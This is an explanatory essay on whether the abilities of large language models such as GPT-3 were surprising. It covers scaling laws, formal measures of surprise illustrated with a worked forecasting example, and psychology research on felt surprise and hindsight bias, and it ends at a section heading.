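# Are the Capabilities of Large Language Models Surprising, and What Should "Surprising" Mean?

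## What is the disagreement about?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Many researchers call the models' progress since about 2019 surprising, but others object to the word. Much of the disagreement concerns GPT-3, a model OpenAI announced in May 2020.

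OpenAI built GPT-3 by making an existing design more than a hundred times larger. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that, "to the surprise of most (including myself)", the benefits of size did not level off as many people had expected. Others argue that GPT-3 was not so surprising. They plot the best scores on a long-standing test of text prediction year by year, and GPT-3 lands somewhat ahead of the line, at a point that ordinary progress would have reached one or two years later. They think the system is remarkable, but also that a careful observer could have seen it coming.

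Those two opinions are compatible because "surprising" can mean either "unexpected" or "impressive". An event is unexpected if a particular person or group gave it a low probability before it happened. It is impressive if its quality or difficulty is remarkable, whether or not anyone predicted it. A colleague who arrives an hour late after ten years of punctuality has done something unexpected but not impressive. Playing a forty-minute concerto from memory is impressive even when the audience expects the pianist to do it.

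Writing about GPT-3 often shifts between calling its capabilities impressive and calling them unexpected. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report, participants "found it remarkable" that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data. A participant who had predicted this could still have found it remarkable. The essay *Larger language models may disappoint you* opens with the complaint that nearly everyone is either too impressed by the growth of these models or not impressed enough. That disagreement is about how good the models are and will become, and it could be settled without knowing who had predicted what.

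### How a language model learns, and how researchers score it

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" will do here.) The model's internal numbers start out random. The training program feeds it a passage, checks what probability it gave to the word that actually follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this over billions of words.

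Those internal numbers are the model's parameters, and researchers usually measure a model's size by counting them. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 has 175 billion and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic done in training. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, so this is about 3 × 10^23 operations.

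Training loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and lower is better. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, builds it up from a quantity called surprisal. Take the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and compute −log2(p). The answer is in bits. A word to which the model gave one chance in two costs 1 bit, and a word to which it gave one chance in eight costs 3. The loss is the average cost over a text of T words:

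loss = −(1/T) × Σ log2 p(word t, given the words before it)

Suppose that in a four-word passage the model gave the true words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. These words contribute 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so the loss is the average, 2 bits per word. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss, here 4, which means that the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. (Many papers use natural logarithms and powers of e, which changes the unit of the loss but not the perplexity.) This calculation measures the model's surprise at the text, whereas the dispute is about people's surprise at the models, although the same logarithm can score a human forecaster too.

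A scaling law is a fitted curve along which the loss falls smoothly as the model, its data and its computing power grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published such curves in January 2020, four months before GPT-3, and some of their trends ran across more than seven orders of magnitude. The usual form is a power law:

L(x) = L∞ + A × x^(−α)

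Here x stands for model size, data or compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss does not go below, A is a constant, and α sets how steeply the curve falls. In language modelling α is small. With an exponent of 0.07, which is about the right size, doubling x removes a little under 5 percent of the loss above the floor, and multiplying x by a hundred removes about 28 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes Kaplan's results as showing that each doubling of the model or the dataset lowers the loss by only a few percent.

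In early 2020, someone with Kaplan's curves could roughly estimate the loss a model of GPT-3's size should reach. The estimate could still have been wrong, because nobody had derived the curves from first principles and different experimental conditions give different slopes. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as "a local empirical model" and warns against taking it for a universal theorem.

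Trends over time are less reliable than trends against computing power. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its codebase, which it had kept out of training. Writing with Tom Cunningham for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the first line through 2026 would have badly underestimated the progress. Whether a result was "on trend" can therefore depend on what the trend is plotted against.

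Hardly anyone uses a language model for its perplexity, so researchers use benchmarks to measure what models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems whose answers can be marked objectively. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions from sources such as practice papers for American university entrance, and random guessing scores about 25 percent on it.

Until GPT-3, researchers usually got good benchmark scores by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on thousands of labelled examples of the task and so changing its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested few-shot learning instead. In this method, the user puts worked examples into the prompt, typically between 10 and 100 in the paper's experiments, and then adds a new case for the model to complete. For translation,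 the prompt might contain a series of English sentences with their French versions, followed by an English sentence alone. The parameters don't change, so whatever the model picks up about the task comes from the prompt.

The two camps disagree about how loss relates to abilities like this one. A lower loss means better prediction on average across a great deal of text, but in 2020 nobody had a formula for working out from a model's loss which tasks it could do. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, one of Andy Matuschak's notes, reproduces a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research and had co-written both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper. Amodei said that the company had found abilities in GPT-3 that it had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and writing Python code, and that it learned from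 a user's tweet that the model could make websites in JavaScript. The account is second-hand, and Amodei was recalling events from years earlier. Still, he had better access to the scaling curves than almost anyone, and OpenAI had not learned from them that GPT-3 would be able to write Python.

### The events in dispute

Arguments about surprise keep returning to the same few events.

- 2012: A neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
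- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, which can write several coherent paragraphs.
- May 2020: OpenAI announces GPT-3, which can take on new tasks from examples in the prompt.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and language models reach the general public.
- 2026: AI systems solve open problems in mathematics, some of them famous.

No single measurement covers all of these. The first concerned error rates on photographs and the last concerned proofs, so a person could easily have foreseen one and been astonished by another. ChatGPT is a difficult case because much of what was new about it in November 2022 was the number of people who had tried it. Reporters called it "breathtaking", "dazzling" and "astounding". Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper quote those adjectives at the start of Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), then look up what experts had predicted.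 They conclude that the progress of 2022 and 2023 did surprise most experts.

### Why anyone cares

People argue about whether the progress of 2020 was surprising because they want to know what to expect in the next few years. Cotra and Piper reason that experts who had underestimated language models would probably do so again, and that massively underestimating near-term progress could be very risky, so they asked researchers to put their forecasts on record. Branwen concluded more harshly from GPT-3 that AI researchers "have no coherent model of how AI progress happens" and that outsiders should therefore discount their reassurances.

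If the trends held all along, however, one can plan by them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist that accompanied the company's loss figures, argues that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a common yardstick and let it inform shared safety standards. This is useful only to the extent that perplexity is a guide to the abilities that make a model dangerous or safe. Someone who thinks that GPT-3's loss was predictable but its abilities were not should find the proposal less reassuring than someone who thinks both were predictable.

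Memory makes it harder to judge whether a result was surprising. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that one would have predicted it. In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen mocked researchers who by then found GPT-3's results "boringly obvious", mere engineering that nobody could ever have doubted. The passage is a partisan's caricature and names nobody, so it is poor evidence of how common the attitude was, but the error it describes would be very easy to make. The opposite error is also possible, since someone who remembers being amazed by GPT-3 may never have had a definite expectation that it violated.

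### What a claim of surprise has to specify

Much of the argument is impossible to settle as people usually state it. In *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, GPT-3's increase in scale "leads to surprising behavior", namely the ability to do tasks with few or no examples. Surprising to whom? The engineers who paid for the training run presumably hoped for something of the sort. To turn a sentence like that into something that a reader can check, its writer has to supply four things:

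1. Who was surprised. OpenAI's staff, academic linguists and professional forecasters held different beliefs.
2. At what date they held the belief. Kaplan's curves came out in January 2020, and a reasonable expectation in 2018 might have been an unreasonable one by that spring.
3. By which quantity. For GPT-3 this could be the loss, the score on a named benchmark, the ability to learn from a prompt, or simply the fact that somebody had paid for a model so large.
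4. What probability they had given it. "I didn't expect that" can cover anything from 40 percent to one in a thousand.

Branwen's account of GPT-3 does fairly well by this standard. It includes a person, a date and two quantities. Branwen had expected a model of closer to 100 billion parameters, and had suspected from the results of other large models that the scaling curves were starting to bend. The account lacks a probability, and Branwen wrote it after seeing the result.

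People who say the capabilities were not surprising need to supply the same four items. A trend line drawn after GPT-3 shows what a forecaster could have said in 2018, but not whether any forecaster said it or how confident a sensible one would have been that the trend would continue. Few records meet the whole standard. One, which Cotra and Piper discuss, comes from a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021. Experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on particular benchmarks a year ahead and gave probabilities for how far off they might be.

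## What can it mean to call a result surprising?

Once a forecaster has written down a probability, we can calculate how surprising the result was in several ways, which can give opposite answers. A hypothetical forecast shows where they differ.

In January a company promises a new language model for December, and a journalist asks Dana, a forecaster, how many of 100 mathematics problems it will solve. Dana gives a probability of one half to the view that scaling continues, with bigger models improving as before, and one half to the view that scaling has stalled. She then works out how many problems she would expect the model to solve in each case.

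| Outcome | If scaling continues | If scaling has stalled | Dana's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model solves 60 or more | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| The model solves fewer than 60 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| The company withdraws the model before anyone tests it | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Her forecast is the average of the two middle columns, because she gives the two views equal weight.

### Surprisal, and why a low probability is not enough

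Surprisal, −log2(p), can score a human forecaster just as it scores a language model guessing the next word, where p is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. An outcome given a probability of 5 percent has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. Dana gave a 50 percent probability to a score of 60 or more, so that result would have a surprisal of 1 bit. A withdrawal, to which she gave about 1 percent, would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits.

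The surprisals of independent events add together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten independent advances an 80 percent chance. Each advance has a surprisal of only 0.32 bits, but the chance of all ten arriving is about 11 percent, and their combined surprisal is 3.2 bits. A person can therefore be right to find the whole sequence unexpected even when every step was rightly unremarkable to them.

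Surprisal is easy to compute from a written forecast, but it is a poor guide to what people find surprising. *What Makes Something Surprising?* (Baras and Na'aman) discusses John and Lisa Robinson of Tennessee, who won $533 million in a lottery at odds of 292 million to one. Their win has a surprisal of 28 bits for anyone who had tried to forecast the winners' names. Yet somebody was likely to win, and strangers have no reason to be more surprised by the Robinsons than by any other couple. *Mutual Information Surprise* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example of darts landing evenly all over a dartboard. Each spot is unlikely to be hit, but nobody learns anything from seeing a dart land there. In an experiment described in *Making sense of surprise*, participants even rated a runner's win as more surprising in the version of the story where they thought it more likely.

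Surprisal also depends on how precisely we describe the result. Suppose the model solves 73 problems, and Dana had spread her 50 percent probability evenly over the 41 scores from 60 to 100. Then "it solved 60 or more" has a surprisal of 1 bit, while "it solved exactly 73" has a surprisal of 6.4 bits. Anyone can make a new system's results look very improbable by describing them in enough detail afterward.

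### Weaver's surprise index

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver proposed comparing the probability of what happened with the probabilities of everything else that might have happened. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the formula. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p1, p2, p3 and so on, and outcome i occurs, then

surprise index = (p1² + p2² + p3² + …) / p(i)

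The numerator is the expected probability, which is the average probability of the outcome that occurs if one could repeat the same lottery or forecast many times. In a fair lottery with N tickets, it is N × (1/N)², or 1/N. Dividing this by the winning ticket's probability, also 1/N, gives an index of 1 however large the lottery. Cook contrasts this with the number of legs on a person picked at random. Nearly everyone has two, so the numerator is close to 1, and any other number of legs gives a very high index.

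The numerator for Dana's forecast is 0.50² + 0.49² + 0.01², or about 0.49. A score of 60 or more has an index of 0.98, about the same as that of a lottery draw, and the withdrawal has an index of 49.

That result depends on Dana having listed only three outcomes. Suppose she lists all 101 possible scores instead, spreads her 50 percent evenly over those from 60 upwards and her 49 percent evenly over those below, and keeps the withdrawal at 1 percent. The numerator shrinks to 0.0102 and the index of the withdrawal falls from 49 to 1.02, even though her opinion about the company has not changed. The index is useful only if the forecaster fixed the list of outcomes beforehand and had some reason for dividing them up that way.

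### Bayesian surprise

Neither surprisal nor Weaver's index depends on whether the observer learned anything. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, proposed measuring surprise by how far an observation changes a person's beliefs. The paper's example is the "snow" on an untuned television. Any particular pattern of snow is extremely improbable, so each frame has a high surprisal, yet snow is boring to watch. When it first appears, it may change the viewer's beliefs a lot, since the viewer may suspect a storm or a child playing with the controls. After a few seconds the viewer expects snow, and further frames don't change those beliefs.

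The usual measure of the movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short. Call the person's belief in a hypothesis before the observation the prior, and the belief afterwards the posterior. For each hypothesis, take the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior, multiply it by the posterior, and add the results:

KL(posterior‖prior) = Σ posterior × log2(posterior / prior)

If the model solves 60 or more, then by Bayes' theorem Dana's belief that scaling continues rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 0.9, and her belief that it has stalled falls to 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. If the company instead withdraws the model, she still believes each view with probability one half, because the withdrawal had a probability of 0.01 under both. The divergence is then zero, even though the withdrawal has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, compared with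 1 bit for solving 60 or more.

KL divergence is not symmetric, so its value depends on whether the prior or the posterior goes first. Baldi puts the prior first, while Wang and colleagues put the posterior first. *Human Perception of Surprise* (Chhibber, Goh and colleagues, 2018) reports that Itti and Baldi allowed either order. Dana's Bayesian surprise of 0.53 bits was calculated with the posterior first. With the prior first, it would be 0.74 bits.

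The choice of which distribution comes first can change who counts as more surprised. Dana's colleague Lev agrees with her about what each view implies, but he is 95 percent sure that scaling has stalled, so he gives a score of 60 or more only a 14 percent chance. When it happens, his belief in a stall drops from 95 to 68 percent. With the posterior first, his Bayesian surprise is 0.53 bits, almost the same as Dana's. With the prior first, it is 0.33 bits, less than half of hers. Under both orderings, Lev is no more surprised than Dana, even though he was nearly sure of the wrong view and she had no view.

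This is because Lev's confidence keeps his beliefs from changing much. Wang and colleagues call this stubbornness. As data accumulate, each new observation changes belief less, and even a rare but important one may have little effect. Their example is the J particle, which lived far longer than other particles of its class. A physicist who had seen many short-lived particles and updated by the usual rule would barely have changed their beliefs about particle lifetimes after one exception.

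For this reason some researchers hesitate to call the quantity surprise. According to *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, some prefer the name "model updating", and recordings of brain activity have linked the quantity and surprisal to different signals.

### Eighteen definitions

*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects ten measures of surprise from research on the brain and on learning. Most come in two versions, depending mainly on whether the observer allows that the world may have just changed, making 18 definitions in all. They fall into four categories by what they measure.

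- Prediction surprise (11 definitions) is the mismatch between a prediction and what happened. Surprisal belongs here.
- Change-point detection surprise (1 definition) is the strength of the evidence that the world has changed.
- Confidence-corrected surprise (2 definitions) takes explicit account of how sure the observer was.
- Information-gain surprise (4 definitions) is the amount by which beliefs moved. Bayesian surprise belongs here.

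Some of the 18 measures always rank events in the same order. One of them is 1 − p, which gives the same ranking as surprisal, so no experiment that relies on the ranking could tell the two apart. Others rank events differently. Several measures of prediction surprise use the distance between a predicted number and the actual one, which matters for benchmark scores. If a forecaster's best guess was 60 and they thought 62 and 95 equally unlikely, surprisal would be the same for both scores, but 95 would be much further from the guess. *Probability and proximity in surprise* (Shogenji, 2021) proposes replacing the probabilistic account with one based on closeness to the truth.

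The change-point measure, called Bayes factor surprise, is the probability of a result under the beliefs the observer started with, divided by its probability under their current beliefs. If Lev began his career as undecided as Dana is now, he would have given a score of 60 or more a 50 percent chance. He now gives it 14 percent, so the ratio is 3.6. Such a result suggests that what Lev has learned since then no longer applies.

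Confidence-corrected surprise also uses an imaginary beginner. The beginner gives every hypothesis equal weight, sees the result, and updates by Bayes' theorem. The measure is the divergence between what the real forecaster believed before the result and what the beginner believes after it:

KL(forecaster's prior‖beginner's posterior)

After a score of 60 or more, the beginner is 90 percent sure that scaling continues. Dana was at 50 percent, so her divergence is 0.74 bits. Lev was at 5 percent, so his divergence is 2.9 bits. By this measure, Dana, who had no view, is much less surprised than Lev, who was confidently wrong.

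Surprisal alone already gave Lev a higher score than Dana, but the confidence correction matters when two people give a result the same probability for different reasons. Suppose there are three hypotheses, under which a result has a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. One person believes each hypothesis equally, and another is certain of the middle one. Both forecast 50 percent, so the result has a surprisal of 1 bit for each of them, but the confidence-corrected figures are 0.49 bits for the undecided person and 1.58 for the certain one. If an old forecast gives only "50 percent", we can't tell whether the forecaster was undecided between hypotheses or certain of one.

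The table compares the measures for Dana and Lev, who both listed the same three outcomes. Bayesian surprise is calculated as a KL divergence with the posterior as the first argument.

| Measure | 60 or more: Dana | 60 or more: Lev | Withdrawal: Dana | Withdrawal: Lev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal (bits) | 1.0 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Weaver's index | 0.98 | 5.3 | 49 | 74 |
| Bayes factor surprise | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
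| Bayesian surprise (bits) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence-corrected surprise (bits) | 0.74 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.71 |

Surprisal and Weaver's index rank the withdrawal far above any score the model could have achieved. That ranking is right if the question is what Dana and Lev expected, but a reader can't tell from either figure whether the event bears on scaling. The other measures do take this into account, but only because Dana and Lev had decided beforehand that their argument was about scaling. The confidence-corrected measure oddly gives Lev 0.71 bits for the withdrawal merely because he was sure of himself, even though the withdrawal is no evidence about scaling. Bayes factor surprise requires a record of what Lev believed at the start of his career, and hardly any real forecaster could supply one.

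### What deserves surprise?

Baras and Na'aman ask which facts merit surprise, regardless of what people feel. On their account, a fact is surprising to someone if that person did not expect it, was right not to expect it, and has reason to find it significant.

The requirement that the person was right not to expect the result excludes shock that comes from carelessness. Suppose you come home on your birthday and walk past your friends' bicycles outside your building. You may be shocked when your friends jump out, but you should have expected the party. People who deny that GPT-3 was surprising often have something like this in mind. Showing that many researchers were sincerely amazed does not answer them, because those researchers may have overlooked evidence that should have led them to expect it.

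By the requirement of significance, the Robinsons' lottery win does not merit a stranger's surprise, and neither does the discovery that a tree has exactly 10,581 leaves. But if the Robinsons are your friends, the same win at the same odds is very surprising. Baras and Na'aman describe three other ways the win could be surprising. The couple might have vowed to spend the money on a vaccine that then worked, which gives the win moral importance. Nostradamus might have predicted it, which would give us reason to revise some deep beliefs about what people can foresee. Or the couple might have won on their 53rd anniversary with the 533rd ticket they had bought, filled out at 5:33 pm, a pattern that is striking even if it means nothing. The couple's probability of winning does not explain any of these differences.

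They also deny that a surprising fact has to be improbable. The sum 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.00003 + 0.000005 + 0.0000008 + … takes its digits from the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, …), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If the sum continues forever in this way, it equals exactly 1/89. Most people who learn this are surprised, but the standard rules of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, and hence a surprisal of zero.

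This objection is sound against a definition of surprise that uses a perfect reasoner's probabilities. It is weaker against a surprisal computed from probabilities a real person wrote down. Someone who has not seen the proof can sensibly give the Fibonacci claim a probability of 10 percent, and their surprisal on learning that it is true is 3.3 bits. Baras and Na'aman concede that if "probability" just means justified expectation, their objection is only about wording.

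Their treatment of significance is easier to dispute. They hold that if two lotteries have the same odds, winning a million dollars in one merits more surprise than winning a dollar in the other. A referee of the paper suggested that the larger win merits only more joy. They reply that surprise is a felt emotion, and that it would be unfitting to feel it as strongly over a dollar. This is plausible as an account of the emotion, but it creates a problem for arguments about AI. Suppose that a new model can write working software and compose passable limericks, and that a forecaster had given each ability a 5 percent chance. On the significance account, the software is more surprising because it matters more to most people. People do talk this way, but it again uses one word for both the unexpected and the impressive, and anyone judging the forecast has to separate the two.

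### Surprise as a sign that something else is going on

In a 1982 book, Paul Horwich offered an account of surprise in which personal importance plays no part. Baras's paper *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?* introduces the problem with two ordinary-looking dice. Ten throws of one give 1642346124, and ten throws of the other give 5555555555. Only the fives make people suspicious, even though, if the dice are fair, both sequences have the same probability of about one in 60 million (26 bits of surprisal).

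According to Horwich, a surprising event is improbable given what we suppose about the circumstances, and it also gives us reason to doubt that supposition. Suppose that before the throws you gave one chance in 100,000 to the die's being loaded so that it always lands on five, and otherwise thought it fair. After ten fives in a row, you should be more than 99.8 percent sure that it is loaded. The jumbled sequence 1642346124 gives you no comparable reason to doubt that the die is fair. Somebody could have rigged the die to produce it, but they could have chosen any of about 60 million sequences, and you had no reason to suspect them of choosing this one.

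The paper points out that Horwich's wording conflates two conditions. The first is that the event casts serious doubt on the supposed circumstances, and the second is that some rival hypothesis would have made the event highly probable. They usually occur together, but either can hold without the other. Belief in the supposed circumstances can fall from 90 to 50 percent even though the only rival gives the event a probability of half a percent, because the supposed circumstances made it even less likely. A rival that makes the event 90 percent likely may also have started at one in a thousand and, if the event was not very improbable to begin with, reduce belief in the supposed circumstances only from 99.9 to 91 percent. Horwich told Baras in correspondence that the first condition was the official account and that a rival was only one way the doubt might arise.

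Lev's case fits both conditions. He thought scaling had stalled, a score of 60 or more made him much less sure of that, and such a score had a 90 percent chance under the rival view. The withdrawal was improbable, but it doesn't change the balance between Dana's two views, so on this account it is not surprising. That verdict would change if Dana added a hypothesis missing from her table, such as that the company had found something dangerous in the model. The paper notes that this is a general limit of Bayesian calculation, in which a hypothesis that had no probability before an event still has none after it. Yet a person may reasonably suspect that their picture of the world is wrong before they have an alternative.

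Horwich's critics have focused on cases where there is no rival explanation. Suppose that experts examine the second die before the throws and prove beyond doubt that it is fair. It then lands on five in ten throws running. George Schlesinger and David Harker argue that we would be just as surprised, perhaps more, although we have no reason to doubt the circumstances and no other explanation. Harker's *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012) concludes that the definition misses important features of surprise and proposes another definition.

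Martin Smith takes the opposite view of such cases in *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising*. He holds that when independent events are each unsurprising, it cannot be surprising that they all happen. Each head from a fair coin is unsurprising, so 92 in a row are too. Baras and Na'aman reject that principle. The arithmetic of surprisal supports them, since one head carries 1 bit and 92 heads carry 92. They add that a combination can be significant when its parts are not. It doesn't matter that Elizabeth Bennet attended a certain ball, or that Mr Darcy did, but a great deal follows from their both being there. This second point is needed because every other sequence of 92 tosses also carries 92 bits.

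Philosophers have argued over whether it is surprising that the constants of physics permit life. Nick Bostrom's advice, according to a review of his book *Anthropic Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, is to abandon "vague talk of what makes events surprising". The reviewer was not satisfied with this part of the book, but the advice is easy to follow, at least partly, for forecasts about AI. One can record the probability Lev gave a result, how far his beliefs moved, and what other explanation the result favours, without deciding which of these is the real surprise.

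Baras's own answer to Schlesinger and Harker is that they are describing a feeling, whereas the account, as later philosophers use it, concerns whether an event calls for an explanation other than chance. Either can occur without the other. A lottery winner is astonished but has no reason to suspect anything but luck. Someone who has watched a coin land heads a thousand times in a row is not surprised when it lands heads again, yet the run still needs explaining. Similarly, a researcher who correctly forecast what a language model would be able to do might not be surprised by the result and still be unable to explain it.

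## Why do feelings of surprise differ from what people had predicted?

How surprised people feel depends on more than how likely they thought the event was. In one of the experiments in *Making sense of surprise*, Rebecca Maguire, Phil Maguire and Mark Keane asked students about rain in two places. In the first, it rains one day a week. In the second, the forecast was for clear, sunny days. The students gave rain the next day nearly the same probability in both places, 15 and 16 percent. Yet on a scale from 1 to 7 they rated their surprise at rain as 2.6 in the first place and 5.2 in the second. (These figures leave out 23 of the 84 students, who put the chance of rain in the first place above 20 percent.)

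A wet day needs no explanation if you believe only that it rains once a week, but it does if the forecast was for sunshine, because something must have gone wrong.

### Surprise as difficulty of explanation

Foster and Keane (2015) turned this idea into a theory in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*. They propose that felt surprise is a person's rough sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. The event and its setting bring related knowledge to mind, which the person uses to connect the two. If your wallet is missing from your pocket, you can quickly think of several explanations, such as theft or having left it in a shop. If the belt you put on this morning is missing, you will struggle to explain it, and Foster and Keane could think of only one explanation, airport security.

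The sense that a result is hard to explain can be called explanatory surprise. A person can feel it even about a result they predicted.

The Maguires and Keane had already found that a ready explanation lowers surprise. They gave 52 students 16 stories. In one, Anna sets her alarm for 7 am before a job interview. Unexpected endings, such as the alarm failing to ring, got an average surprise rating of 4.95. The average was 4.46 when the story included a cause, such as a power cut in the night, and 5.04 when it included an irrelevant detail instead.

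In another experiment, reading an explanation reduced students' surprise much more than thinking one up. Students who only read the stories rated their surprise at 5.01 on average, while those who had to think up an explanation before rating it averaged 4.84. A third group read endings that already contained the most common of these explanations, for instance that the alarm's batteries had run out, and averaged 3.97.

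Foster and Keane ran eight experiments with similar stories, all on students at University College Dublin. Some stories had familiar endings, which people can readily explain, and others had unfamiliar ones. In one story, Rebecca comes out of the sea and finds that her skin has turned red or, in the unfamiliar version, turquoise. The last three experiments added a keyword that either helped participants explain the ending or misled them. For example, "circus" helps to explain why a rhino would charge through a French café, but not why one's next-door neighbour would be there.

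| Experiment | Students | What Foster and Keane varied | Average result (surprise from 1 to 7 unless stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | Familiar or unfamiliar ending | 3.74 or 5.19 |
| 2 | 40 | Partial explanation in the story, or none | 2.90 or 4.41 |
| 3 | 40 | Students first explained the ending, or answered simple questions about the story | 4.40 or 5.27 |
| 4 | 60 | As in 3, and whether the setting was routine or unusual for the character | 5.09 or 5.56; the setting made no difference |
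| 5 | 40 | Students had to give one explanation or three | Familiar endings: 3.17 or 3.75. Unfamiliar: 5.72 or 5.76 |
| 6a | 32 | Helpful or misleading keyword | 1.73 or 1.48 explanations per story |
| 6b | 32 | The same keywords | 4.52 or 5.37 |
| 6c | 32 | The same keywords | No overall difference in estimated probability |

Students rated unfamiliar endings as more surprising in every experiment that measured surprise. This alone is weak support for the theory, because students also thought those endings less probable (10 percent against 37 percent in experiment 6c). Experiment 5 is better evidence, because students were more surprised by a lost wallet when they had to write down three explanations instead of one, and it is hard to see why that should make the loss seem less probable. The keywords also changed surprise ratings without clearly changing probability ratings. However, different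 students gave the two kinds of rating, and 32 people are too few to rule out a modest effect on probability.

Foster and Keane's Experiments 3 and 4 conflict with the earlier finding that thinking up one's own explanation makes little difference to surprise. This may be because their comparison participants had to answer questions about the story, while those in the earlier study only read it and rated their surprise. So it remains unclear whether guessing at an explanation is enough to reduce surprise.

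Probability is still relevant. Among the unexpected endings in *Making sense of surprise*, those that students rated less probable tended to be more surprising, with a correlation of −0.52. But these ratings may have depended partly on how easy the endings were to explain. Students gave the unexpected endings an average probability of 15 percent, and gave the same endings with a cause added 24 percent. An ending with a cause added cannot be more probable than the ending alone, since every night on which a power cut occurs and the alarm fails is also a night on which the alarm fails.

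### How surprise disappears afterwards

Pezzo's 2003 model separates surprise into two stages. *Learning From Surprise* (Munnich and Ranney, 2019) describes them as initial surprise, which comes from a violated expectation, and resultant surprise, which comes from failing to make sense of the event. According to Foster and Keane, Pezzo expected people who make sense of an outcome to show hindsight bias, which means they think afterwards that they had seen it coming. People who fail to make sense of it would stay surprised and avoid the bias.

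A researcher in 2019 might have given a 5 percent chance to a language model learning new tasks from examples in its prompt, and been startled when GPT-3 did so. The researcher might then have reasoned that because the internet is full of lists and worked examples, a model that predicts text well would have to continue such patterns. By 2022 the result might seem obvious, and the researcher might sincerely remember having expected it. A colleague who had given the same result a 60 percent chance, but never found an explanation they believed, might still be amazed.

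Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 with much simpler material. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, he gave students a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence that reported one of the outcomes as fact. Each of these four groups was told a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false.

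Students who weren't told who won gave a British victory a 34 percent chance. Those told that the British had won thought the account of the war alone justified 57 percent. A Gurkha victory got 21 percent from students who weren't told who won and 38 percent from those told that the Gurkhas had. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an outcome raised the average probability people gave it in all 24 comparisons, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points. The report multiplied an outcome's judged odds by more when the outcome had seemed less likely.

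The reports also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, and those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. We can easily do the same with AI. After GPT-3, Kaplan's scaling curves look like the most important results of early 2020, and we easily forget other results from that time that might have mattered if GPT-3 had failed.

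In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. In a third, students who knew the outcome guessed how students who did not know it had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. So people who know how something turned out overestimate how well they and others could have foreseen it.

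None of these students had tried to predict the event they were judging. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied how people remembered forecasts they had actually made, which is closer to the argument about AI. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked people for the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to remember their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

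Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, repeated the second experiment and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, did not find the bias. These results don't justify assuming that everyone's memory of 2020 is off by Fischhoff's ten points, or off at all.

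### When the outcome is a scientific result

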